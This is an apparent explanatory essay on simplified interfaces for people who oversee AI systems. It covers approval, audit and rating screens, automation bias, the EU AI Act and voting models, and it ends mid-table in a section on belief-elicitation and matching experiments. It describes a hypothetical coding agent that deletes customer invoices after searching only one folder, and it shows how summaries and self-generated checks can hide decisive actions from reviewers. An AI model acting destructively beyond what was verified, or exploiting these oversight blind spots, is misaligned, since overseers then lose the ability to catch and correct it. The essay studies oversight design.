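# Simplified interfaces for people who oversee AI: participation and understanding

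## What overseers of AI do and what an interface can hide from them

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce or do, with some power to correct it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) defines it as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. The paper reports on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Interface design concerns a slightly wider group, so here an overseer is anyone who rates, audits or approves what an AI system produces or does. Some overseers are paid raters, some are compliance staff, and a great many are ordinary users whose software occasionally stops to ask permission.

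Nearly all overseers of AI work through a screen, and designers have good reason to keep it simple, because people abandon tedious review work or never start it. But overseers cannot check what the designer has removed from the screen. Whether simpler screens increase participation but reduce understanding is an open question, and the answer may differ between screens.

### One deletion, three screens

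Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to tidy up a software project. The agent finds a folder of 214 files named "exports", searches the program's source code for that name, finds no mention, and prepares a command to delete the folder. The files are customers' invoices. A billing script reads them every month, but it is in another folder that the agent did not search. Version control, which keeps old copies of the code so that developers can undo mistakes, does not track the invoices, so it could not restore them.

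A reviewer might see this deletion on any of three screens. The first is a single line with the command, the folder's name, and yes and no buttons. The second shows a plan: remove unused files, update the build settings, run the tests. The third and longest is the trace, which records the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots, and here has sixty steps. Only the trace holds the evidence that the deletion is a mistake. That evidence is in step 23, which is easy to overlook and shows the search with the name of the one folder it covered.

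Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has screens like these. Its Manual mode asks for permission before most file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and in its plan mode the agent proposes changes without making them. Agent systems also often provide a trace, though making it informative without overwhelming the reader is still a hard design problem, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Sometimes there is no screen. When Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, a deletion command generally runs without a prompt if the files are inside the project's working folder. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place.

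### Approving, auditing and rating

The developer who answers the prompt is approving, which means deciding on an action before it happens. Of the three jobs, only approving can still save the invoices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions, and lists deletion, money transfers and permission changes among the actions that need explicit oversight. For low-risk navigation, logging and a check afterwards may be enough.

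After an agent has acted, an auditor reads the record of what it did, works out whether it was right, and perhaps changes the rules for next time. It is easy to audit the wrong record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, separates the review of an agent's code from the approval of its actions, because a command can delete data and leave no sign in the resulting code. An auditor who compares the project's code before and after the tidying would see slightly neater code and no sign of any deleted data. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

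A rater compares AI outputs and records which is better. Developers use these records, called preference labels, to train or evaluate models. Suppose a rater compares the closing messages from two runs of the same task. In one, the agent reports that it removed 214 unused files. In the other, it reports that it left a folder alone because it could not establish what reads it. Preferring the first message deletes nothing, but it may make a later model more likely to delete things. A rater's mistake can therefore affect everyone who uses the next model, while an approver's mistake affects one project.

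One person may do several of these jobs at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use agents for their own ends also have to oversee them, and that developers can use these interactions for further training. Oversight in practice also extends beyond the three jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at one large company, and found four forms of oversight work: setting limits and planning with the agent, both before it acts, then watching it run and reviewing the result.

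### Five ways to simplify

A simplification is any change that leaves an overseer less to read, weigh or answer. There are five quite different kinds, and a designer may use several together.

The simplest way an interface can hide something is by leaving out detail. The one-line prompt shows the command but not the list of files, so the reviewer never sees a file name containing "invoice". This kind of omission is at least easy to notice, because a reviewer who wants the list knows there must be one.

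Omissions are harder to notice in a summary because it reads as complete. "Remove unused files" leaves out the agent's search, its result and the mistaken inference that the files were unused. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this problem "compression". The user receives a concise result after many steps, and the summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. The benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that never reached the user, including assumptions that an agent made because the instructions were incomplete. The invoices are lost because of an assumption of this kind. A longer plan would not necessarily help, though. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a system for reviewing coding agents' plans, motivated by the problem that a plan can contain many changes, assumptions and details with no indication of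 which ones need the developer's attention.

A verdict, such as a green tick beside "tests passed", adds something to the screen but simplifies the interface by leaving the overseer less to weigh. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the example, every test would pass because no test opens an invoice. The source of the tick also matters because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, the system that acted may also generate the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action.

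Designers can also limit the answers a reviewer can give. With only yes and no buttons, a reviewer cannot answer "not until you know who reads these files." *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. If a reviewer only says "no" to moving invoices, it is unclear whether the agent may move them somewhere else instead. Claude Code's plan mode usually offers three answers: approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning and say what to change. A reviewer who picks the first answer decides with one click both whether the plan is good and who will review the actions that follow.

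Finally, an organisation can show raters the unaltered item but withhold its rules for using or paying for their answers. A rater can then judge the two closing messages well without knowing whether the label will train a model or only grade it, how the company will combine the label with other people's, or whether pay depends on agreeing with the majority.

### Participation and three kinds of understanding

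Participation means how many people take up the oversight task, finish it and continue with it, and how many items they cover. Interfaces are usually simplified to increase it. According to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a default that asks for approval of every file write and command is safe, but developers cannot start a large task and walk away, and some bypass the permission checks altogether. Those who bypass the checks do not participate, however informative the prompts would have been.

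Understanding is less of a single thing. An overseer can have, or lack, each of the following:

- Understanding of the action: knowing what the AI did or proposes to do, and whether it is right.
- Understanding of the mechanism: knowing how the AI system, or the scheme that uses the overseer's answers, turns inputs into results.
- Understanding of the consequences: knowing what one's own answer will bring about, and so how best to answer.

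An overseer can understand an agent's action, how the agent works, or the consequences of an approval without understanding the other two. An accountant who recognises the invoices in the folder understands the action well enough to refuse it, without knowing how a language model selects commands. The engineer who built the agent may be able to explain how it works but still can't tell from the one-line prompt what the folder contains. A reviewer may understand a harmless command and rightly approve it, but do so by picking "Yes, and switch to auto mode", an option that Claude Code adds to certain prompts, without realising that later actions will mostly go to a classifier. Working developers probably have the most trouble understanding how the agent works. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners often understand agents through what they can directly observe and review, but are less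 clear about decisions and data use behind the scenes.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer must have power over the system or its effects, self-control, fitting intentions and "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what effects they will have. The overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve the aims of the oversight. By this standard, a simplified interface can remove things an overseer has no use for without making oversight less effective.

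It also follows that a single design choice can affect the three kinds of understanding differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow. In other cases, the reviewer has fewer answers to choose from but better understands what each one does.

### Accepting what is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Overreliance refers to a particular case in which an overseer accepts a wrong AI output or action. Automation bias often leads to overreliance, but overreliance can have other causes. A developer who approves the deletion based on the one-line prompt may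 have checked everything there was to check. Telling that developer to be more vigilant would achieve little, because the problem is with the screen.

To measure overreliance, testers need to know which items are faulty, and they rarely know this in everyday work. So they plant faults, known as seeded errors. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they reject. If a reviewer checks 100 deletion requests, 10 with a seeded error and 90 sound, and rejects 7 of the 10 and 18 of the 90, the catch rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 20%. The two rates need to be read together, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on both. If a new screen raises the catch rate from 70% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%, it may only have made reviewers more likely to reject items, without making them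 better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

### The supervisor's problem before AI agents

The worry that supervisors of machines understand too little goes back at least to the control rooms of process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which deteriorates without use, and a sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. Watching is also hard because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation thus erodes the skill and awareness its supervisors need, especially when it works well and they rarely have to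 step in.

Several of Bainbridge's remarks also apply to approval screens. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "yes" requires much less than copying a number. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. Otherwise the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. This warning is relevant to planting errors in live work.

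Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators turn from active participants into passive processors of information and lose "situation awareness", their grasp of what is going on. One proposed remedy is to use a level of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, to keep the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this approach in a control task. Mitchell and colleagues apply this older research to AI agents and add further difficulties, chiefly that agents generate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them and that users tire of approving them. Their paper is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The older research may even understate the problem with agents. Bainbridge noted that the operators of the time had previously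 done the work manually and could draw on those skills, whereas many people who now supervise agents never learned to do the task themselves.

### What European law requires

The European Union has put part of this concern into its AI Act. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the design of high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, let people oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

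- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Knowing a system's capacities and limitations roughly corresponds to understanding the mechanism, and interpreting its output to understanding the action. The article does not mention what an organisation will later do with the overseer's answers or prescribe how much a screen must show. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must enable awareness of automation bias, which is a much weaker duty than ensuring that overseers catch errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division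 of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, as asymmetric.

The Act's scope is also narrower than the everyday idea of oversight. In a talk that Langer and colleagues include, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act covers only oversight during use by someone able to intervene. On that reading, it excludes rating answers for training and much of the auditing done afterwards. A coding agent that tidies a developer's project would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

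Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), delayed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Legislators said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

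### When less detail might inform better

In the invoice example, showing the full trace is safer only if the reviewer reads as far as step 23, and someone who has answered thirty prompts since lunch probably will not. Asking the reviewer questions more often may not help either, since constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* also acknowledges.

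A screen shorter than the plan could read, "Delete 214 files, mostly invoices. No backup. Searched one folder for uses." Most reviewers would understand the action better from this than from the full sixty-step trace. But a person or program has to pick those facts out of the sixty steps, and an agent that overlooked the billing script is not well placed to do so.

A fair test compares the simpler screen with how overseers actually use the fuller one, not with what an ideal reader could learn from it. Something is lost if people who use the simpler screen know less about the action, the mechanism or the consequences than they would have with the fuller one. That loss may be acceptable if enough additional people take part, and for some screens and some jobs there may be no loss.

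## When more reviewers can make up for weaker review

A few simple models give the number of extra reviewers needed to make up for weaker review, though in some cases no number is enough. The models use error rates, not measures of understanding, so they apply to the tradeoff only where people who understand an item less also judge it less accurately.

### Coverage and catch rate

If at most one person looks at each item, and many items get no look at all, the calculation is short:

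errors caught = errors present × share of items reviewed × catch rate

Suppose coding agents take 1,000 actions in a week and 50 of them are faulty. With a detailed screen, auditors review 20% of the actions and catch 70% of the faults in them, or 7 faults. A simpler screen triples coverage to 60% but halves the catch rate to 35%, so the auditors catch 10 or 11. If coverage had risen only to 35%, they would have caught 6, and the simpler screen would have been worse. Auditors catch more faults with the simpler screen when coverage rises by a larger factor than the catch rate falls.

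Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the possible gain depends on the starting point. Auditors who cover 20% of items could at most cover five times as many, and at full coverage they would break even with a catch rate of 14%. Auditors who already cover 80% would need a catch rate of at least 56%. Simplification can therefore help more with logs that hardly anyone reads than with prompts that nearly everyone answers.

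In bowel cancer screening, a simple check competes with a better one. Colonoscopy is the most reliable way to find cancers and their precursors, but Brenner and Hoffmeister (2026), in *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening*, point out that it requires thorough bowel cleansing and medical capacity that many countries lack. The simpler option is a stool test every year or two, with a colonoscopy only for people who test positive. A Spanish trial, COLONPREV, randomly offered one or the other to 57,000 people. *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* reports that after ten years the risk of dying from the disease was 0.22% in the colonoscopy group and 0.24% in the stool test group, and counts this as no difference. Turnout probably explains only part of the result, since 20% took up the colonoscopy and between 18% and 30% took part in each round of stool tests. Repeating the stool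 test and following up positive results with colonoscopies presumably helped too. The closest equivalent in AI oversight would be a simple screen that decides which items get a detailed review.

The formula assumes that coverage does not affect the catch rate, which is doubtful when the same people do the extra reviewing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred agent actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. The number of errors present can also change. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The formula also assumes that the additional items contain as many faults as the rest, and it ignores false alarms. Ordinary logs are enough to measure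 coverage, but measuring the catch rate requires seeding errors throughout whole working sessions.

### Majority voting

Developers often have several raters judge the same item and use the majority's answer. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result about such votes in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing it, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right increases as the group grows, and approaches 100%.

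With three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Each reviewer is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 65% of the time | 72% | 85% | 90% |
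| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 20% |

If a simpler screen lowers individual accuracy from 80% to 65%, eleven reviewers still do worse than the original three, and it takes seventeen to match them, nearly six times as many people per item. If the screen lowers accuracy below 50%, each additional pair of reviewers makes the majority vote less accurate, so a single reviewer would be better.

A simpler screen may also add new reviewers who are less accurate than the existing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. If two newcomers who are right 55% of the time join three reviewers who are right 80% of the time, and all five votes count equally, the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, even though every reviewer does better than chance.

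The jury theorem requires a correct answer. There clearly is one for a deletion that destroys invoices, but reasonable people disagree about the risk of many other actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some preference labels record taste, so they can be even further from having a correct answer. A larger panel then gives a better estimate of what people prefer, which may be what the developer wants, but the jury theorem no longer applies.

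### One misleading summary for everybody

Independence is the assumption that simplification is most likely to break. Reviewers who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because their votes have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence as one such cause. In the invoice example, the plan's "remove unused files" would mislead a hundred reviewers as easily as one. With the full trace, one reviewer might notice that the agent had searched only one folder, and another might recognise the folder's name, but reviewers who see only the plan can't notice either detail.

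Suppose a summary omits the decisive fact for one item in ten, and every reviewer gets those items wrong. On the other nine, each reviewer is right 89% of the time, so each is right 80% of the time overall. Eleven reviewers with 80% accuracy would reach 99% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Eleven reviewers using this summary would reach 90%, and a thousand would do no better, because the remaining errors come from facts the summary omits.

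A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. Then *n* reviewers are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eleven reviewers are worth 2.75, and no panel of any size is worth more than 3.3. The formula assumes that all pairs of reviewers are about equally correlated, and it converts only loosely into accuracy. In the example of the faulty summaries, ρ is 0.44 and the formula makes the eleven reviewers worth two, while their majority is actually about as accurate as three independent ones.

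*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to AI models that judge text. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each pair relate logically, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per pair. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

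People did better on this measure. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and they were reading short texts, not an AI system's account of its own work. Measuring how much a shared summary raises the correlation among human overseers would require an experiment in which several people review the same seeded errors, with some groups seeing the summary and others the source material.

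### One objection or a majority

An approval system can block an action when any one reviewer objects, or only when most of them do. The choice makes a large difference when reviewers are weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6%. Five independent reviewers with that catch rate would all miss a bad action 48% of the time (0.864⁵), so they would stop it 52% of the time if any one of them could block it. If three of the five had to object, they would stop it only 2% of the time, compared with 13.6% for one reviewer alone.

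Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 5% of actions are faulty, and each reviewer catches 13.6% of those and wrongly rejects 3% of the sound ones. One such reviewer is right about 93% of the time, well above Condorcet's threshold. A majority of five is right about 95% of the time, but only because it approves almost everything. A majority catches more faulty actions than a single reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of them.

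Letting anyone block has its own cost, because false alarms accumulate too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides both rates for several approval screens. With a conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of legitimate ones. With the paper's own and most informative design, they refused 76% and 14%. The participants decided singly, so the figures below for groups of five are calculations that assume independence:

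| Screen and rule | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt, one reviewer | 45% | 8% |
| Conventional prompt, any of five | 95% | 35% |
| Conventional prompt, majority of five | 41% | 1% |
| Informative screen, one reviewer | 76% | 14% |
| Informative screen, any of five | over 99% | 53% |
| Informative screen, majority of five | 91% | 2% |

A majority of five reviewers does better than a single reviewer in both columns when they use the informative screen. With the conventional prompt, a majority raises fewer false alarms but catches slightly fewer unsafe requests than one person would. Five people using that prompt catch most unsafe requests only if any one of them can block a request, which stops about a third of legitimate work. Developers who faced that many refusals would probably start bypassing the system, and participation would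 fall again.

Shared errors also weaken the blocking rule. If all five reviewers in the first calculation rely on the same misleading prompt and always make the same mistakes, they stop 13.6% of bad actions, the same as a single reviewer. If their errors were fully independent, they would stop 52%. Real groups that share a screen probably fall in between.

### When checking is worth the effort

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but people choose how hard to look. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of such a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. In its simplest form, a person checks when

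chance of an error × loss avoided by checking > effort of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when checking a draft saves time. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one important defect, that the chance that the checker has still missed it falls exponentially with time spent looking, and that the checker knows the error rate. Let κ be the average time to find a defect when there is one, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time lost later if nobody finds it. Checking saves time only if the error rate is above κ / (*c* − *R*). With κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, the threshold is 0.85%.

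Simplifying an interface can raise or lower κ. Suppose that 10% of items are faulty. With κ at 5 minutes, the best policy is to check each item for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of items go out with an undetected fault. If a better screen puts the decisive facts at the top and κ falls to 2 minutes, the best checking time falls to about 7 minutes and undetected faults fall to 0.34% of items, so the simpler screen both saves effort and improves results. Suppose instead that the screen leaves the evidence out, and the reviewer has to search other folders for it, which raises κ to 100 minutes. The threshold rises to 17%, above the actual error rate, so a reasonable reviewer stops checking and all of the faults get through. If the reviewer can't get the evidence at all, more effort or motivation won't help.

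A screen can also change how likely an error seems. In Lijo's model, with κ at 5, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per item but lets through ten times as many faults. Once the later consequences of those faults are included, the reviewer has lost more than half an hour per item. A green tick that makes people overconfident could have this effect, and a product team that measured only completion time would see an improvement.

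When errors are rare, approving without looking can be reasonable for the individual. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, careful reading always reveals it, and the developer loses an hour to each harmful action, then reading saves the developer 3.6 seconds per prompt on average. A developer who needs 20 seconds to read a prompt properly does better to click "yes". But if the company loses 100 hours to the same action, reading saves the company an average of 6 minutes per prompt. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interests formally. In the model, workers who delegate too much and check too little are acting rationally and without bias, but their employer may be worse off than before it had AI. A tiny difference in how well someone can verify may also switch them from careful checking to none.

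Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concludes that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee them. If the error rate is low enough, it may be right to stop checking, provided the calculation includes everybody's losses and not just the reviewer's. But someone has to establish that the rate is that low. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, auditors would have to check 352 items of the same kind and find no faults.

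In five maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied on AI less when checking was easier or the reward for a correct answer was larger. This supports the general idea but not any particular threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions. Only experiments can show how long people need to find a fault on a given screen, what error rate they believe they face, and how their effort responds to either.

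Under the cost-benefit model, adding reviewers can also lead each of them to check less. Suppose any one of five people can block an action and each catches half of the bad ones. The other four together miss only one bad action in sixteen, so each person's check prevents a sixteenth of the harm it would prevent if that person worked alone. If everyone takes this into account, they all check less, and the group catches fewer bad actions than you would predict from the catch rate of a single reviewer working alone.

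## Experiments that withhold the rules from the people who report

If people check less when they gain less from it, an obvious remedy is to pay them for accuracy. The payer must then decide how much to explain about the payment. Economists have run experiments on this, and on how to explain other rules that turn people's answers into results. Participants stated the odds that a computer had picked a red urn, or ranked four small cash prizes, rather than overseeing AI. But these experiments are the most direct tests of what withholding the rules does, because the experimenters knew the best answer and varied what people learned about the rules.

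### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule sets a payment based on the probability someone states and what then happens. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) defines a rule as proper if people can expect their highest score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a rule pays one cent for each percentage point a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 60% earns 60 cents if the event happens and 40 cents if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has a 60% chance would do best to state 100%, which earns 60 cents on average, while stating 60% earns 52 cents.

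The quadratic scoring rule fixes this, but only for people who don't mind risk. Cautious people may still move their answers towards 50% to make the payment vary less. The binarized scoring rule instead rewards people with chances of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should answer honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule with a prize of $8. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and the participant states a probability *q* that it picked red. The chance of winning is then

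1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red, and 1 − *q*² if it is blue.

For someone who believes that red is 80% likely, the possible answers work out as follows:

| Stated probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
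| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honesty gives the best overall chance of winning, but only by a small margin. In general, a misreport lowers that chance by the square of its size, so an answer that is off by ten percentage points lowers it by one percentage point. With an $8 prize, this reduces expected winnings by 8 cents.

### What seeing the odds did

The participants were students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the screen gave the chance that the computer had picked the red urn, for instance 8 in 10, and the first question only asked for that chance back. Danz and colleagues counted any other answer as a false report. They told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. Beyond that, five groups of about 60 learned different things:

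| Group | What else participants learned | False reports, all odds | False reports, odds other than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | How the prize draw works, and the chances of winning for any guess | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a calculator that combines the two chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description | How the prize draw works, in words only | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No Information | Nothing about the payoffs except the size of the prize | 21.7% | 20.3% |
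| Feedback, first two rounds | After each round, the chance of winning that their guesses had earned | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | The same | 34.1% | 40.5% |

The Information group gave almost twice as many false reports as the No Information group, which saw no payoffs. Only 15% of the Information group answered the first question correctly in every round, compared with half of the No Information group.

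Their false answers also leaned towards the middle, and the table of chances shows why. If someone believes the urn is 80% likely to be red, moving the answer to 70% raises the chance of winning with a blue urn by 15 points and lowers it with a red urn by only 5. Red is four times as likely, so the move still reduces the overall chance of winning. Some participants probably failed to combine the two chances, a step the calculator helped with. Others may have wanted to hedge, accepting a slightly lower chance in the likely case for a higher one in the unlikely case. One participant said they stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

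Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the odds were not 50%, 38% of the Information group's false reports came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the chances and 37% from something else about the payoffs. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. In a separate test, 162 people chose among the pairs of chances without being asked about their beliefs, and most of them also failed to choose the best one.

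In the Feedback group, false reports increased as participants saw what their guesses had earned, but mostly towards the nearer extreme rather than the middle. At odds other than 50%, the share of answers that erred towards the nearer extreme rose from 15% to 28%, while the share that erred towards the middle rose from 3% to 9%. Danz and colleagues take the increase in false reports as further evidence of the pull towards the middle, but their own breakdown only partly supports that.

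The Information group was more likely to say they understood how the experimenters calculated their pay (80% against 72% in the No Information group), but less likely to give the answer that paid best. The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition without showing payoffs, men rated their chance of having won 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they showed the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

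### How far the result holds

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of many such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of asking for beliefs discourage honest answers. Neither paper adds much independent evidence, since a reanalysis can't show what would happen in another laboratory and the review is by the original authors. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a repeat with new participants but recruited only 8 of the planned 140.

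Online experiments provide some support. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with asking people what they thought, without paying for accuracy. According to the summary *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people found the binarized rule harder, took longer over it and made systematically larger errors, and being good with numbers did not help.

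The main counter-evidence comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. On an easy question whose correct answer was 60%, 97% of participants who saw the binarized payoffs answered correctly, compared with 92% of those who saw none. On a coin toss, 85% of those who saw the payoffs answered correctly, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Neither version was consistently better on harder questions. Healy and Kagel suspect that the screens in Pittsburgh caused much of the trouble. Participants there set their answer by clicking on a slider, and the payoffs changed as they clicked, while the stated odds may have been too small to stand out. So the harm from showing payoffs probably depends a good deal on where and how the designer shows them.

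Healy and Kagel also tried the improper rule from the forecasting example, under which someone who believes 60% does best by stating 100%. About 90% of individuals still stated 60%. People may answer honestly out of habit or a dislike of lying, without working out which answer pays best. The accurate answers in the No Information group therefore don't prove that participants understood, or even believed, that honesty paid best.

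### Teaching the procedure or its main property

An experiment on rankings tested understanding directly. It used deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches people to places, such as medical graduates to hospital jobs or children to schools. Everyone submits a ranking of the places, and then:

1. Each person without a place applies to the highest one on their list that has not yet rejected them.
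2. Each place provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others.
3. The two steps repeat until there are no more rejections, when the provisional matches become final.

Because every acceptance is provisional, you lose nothing by asking for your favourite first. If it rejects you, you can still displace someone with lower priority at your second choice. This makes the procedure strategy-proof for applicants. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) defines a strategy-proof mechanism as one in which reporting truthfully is a best response whatever the other participants do.

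Many people miss this. The American programme that matches medical graduates to jobs prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, but Li cites a survey in which 17% of applicants said they had not.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, recruited 542 people, some at Cornell University and some online. Each competed with three computerised participants for four prizes of different value. The procedure was always the same, but five groups received different descriptions of it:

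- **Traditional mechanics:** the full procedure, with training in working out the result.
- **Menu mechanics:** an equivalent calculation in two stages. The other participants' rankings determine which prizes you could obtain, and you receive the one of these that you ranked highest. This group learned every step of both stages.
- **Menu property:** the two-stage outline alone, without the method for finding the obtainable prizes.
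- **Textbook property:** a statement that the ranking you submit gets you a prize at least as high on that ranking as any other ranking would.
- **Almost no information:** a statement that the procedure tries to give people prizes they ranked highly.

After playing ten rounds for money, everyone took an 18-question test of whether they understood strategy-proofness. Questions included whether ranking the most valuable prize second could ever help. In the table, "straightforward play" means ranking the prizes from most to least valuable.

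| Description | Test score | Straightforward play |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% of rounds |
| Traditional mechanics | 56% | 56% |
| Menu mechanics | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook property | 62% | 53% |
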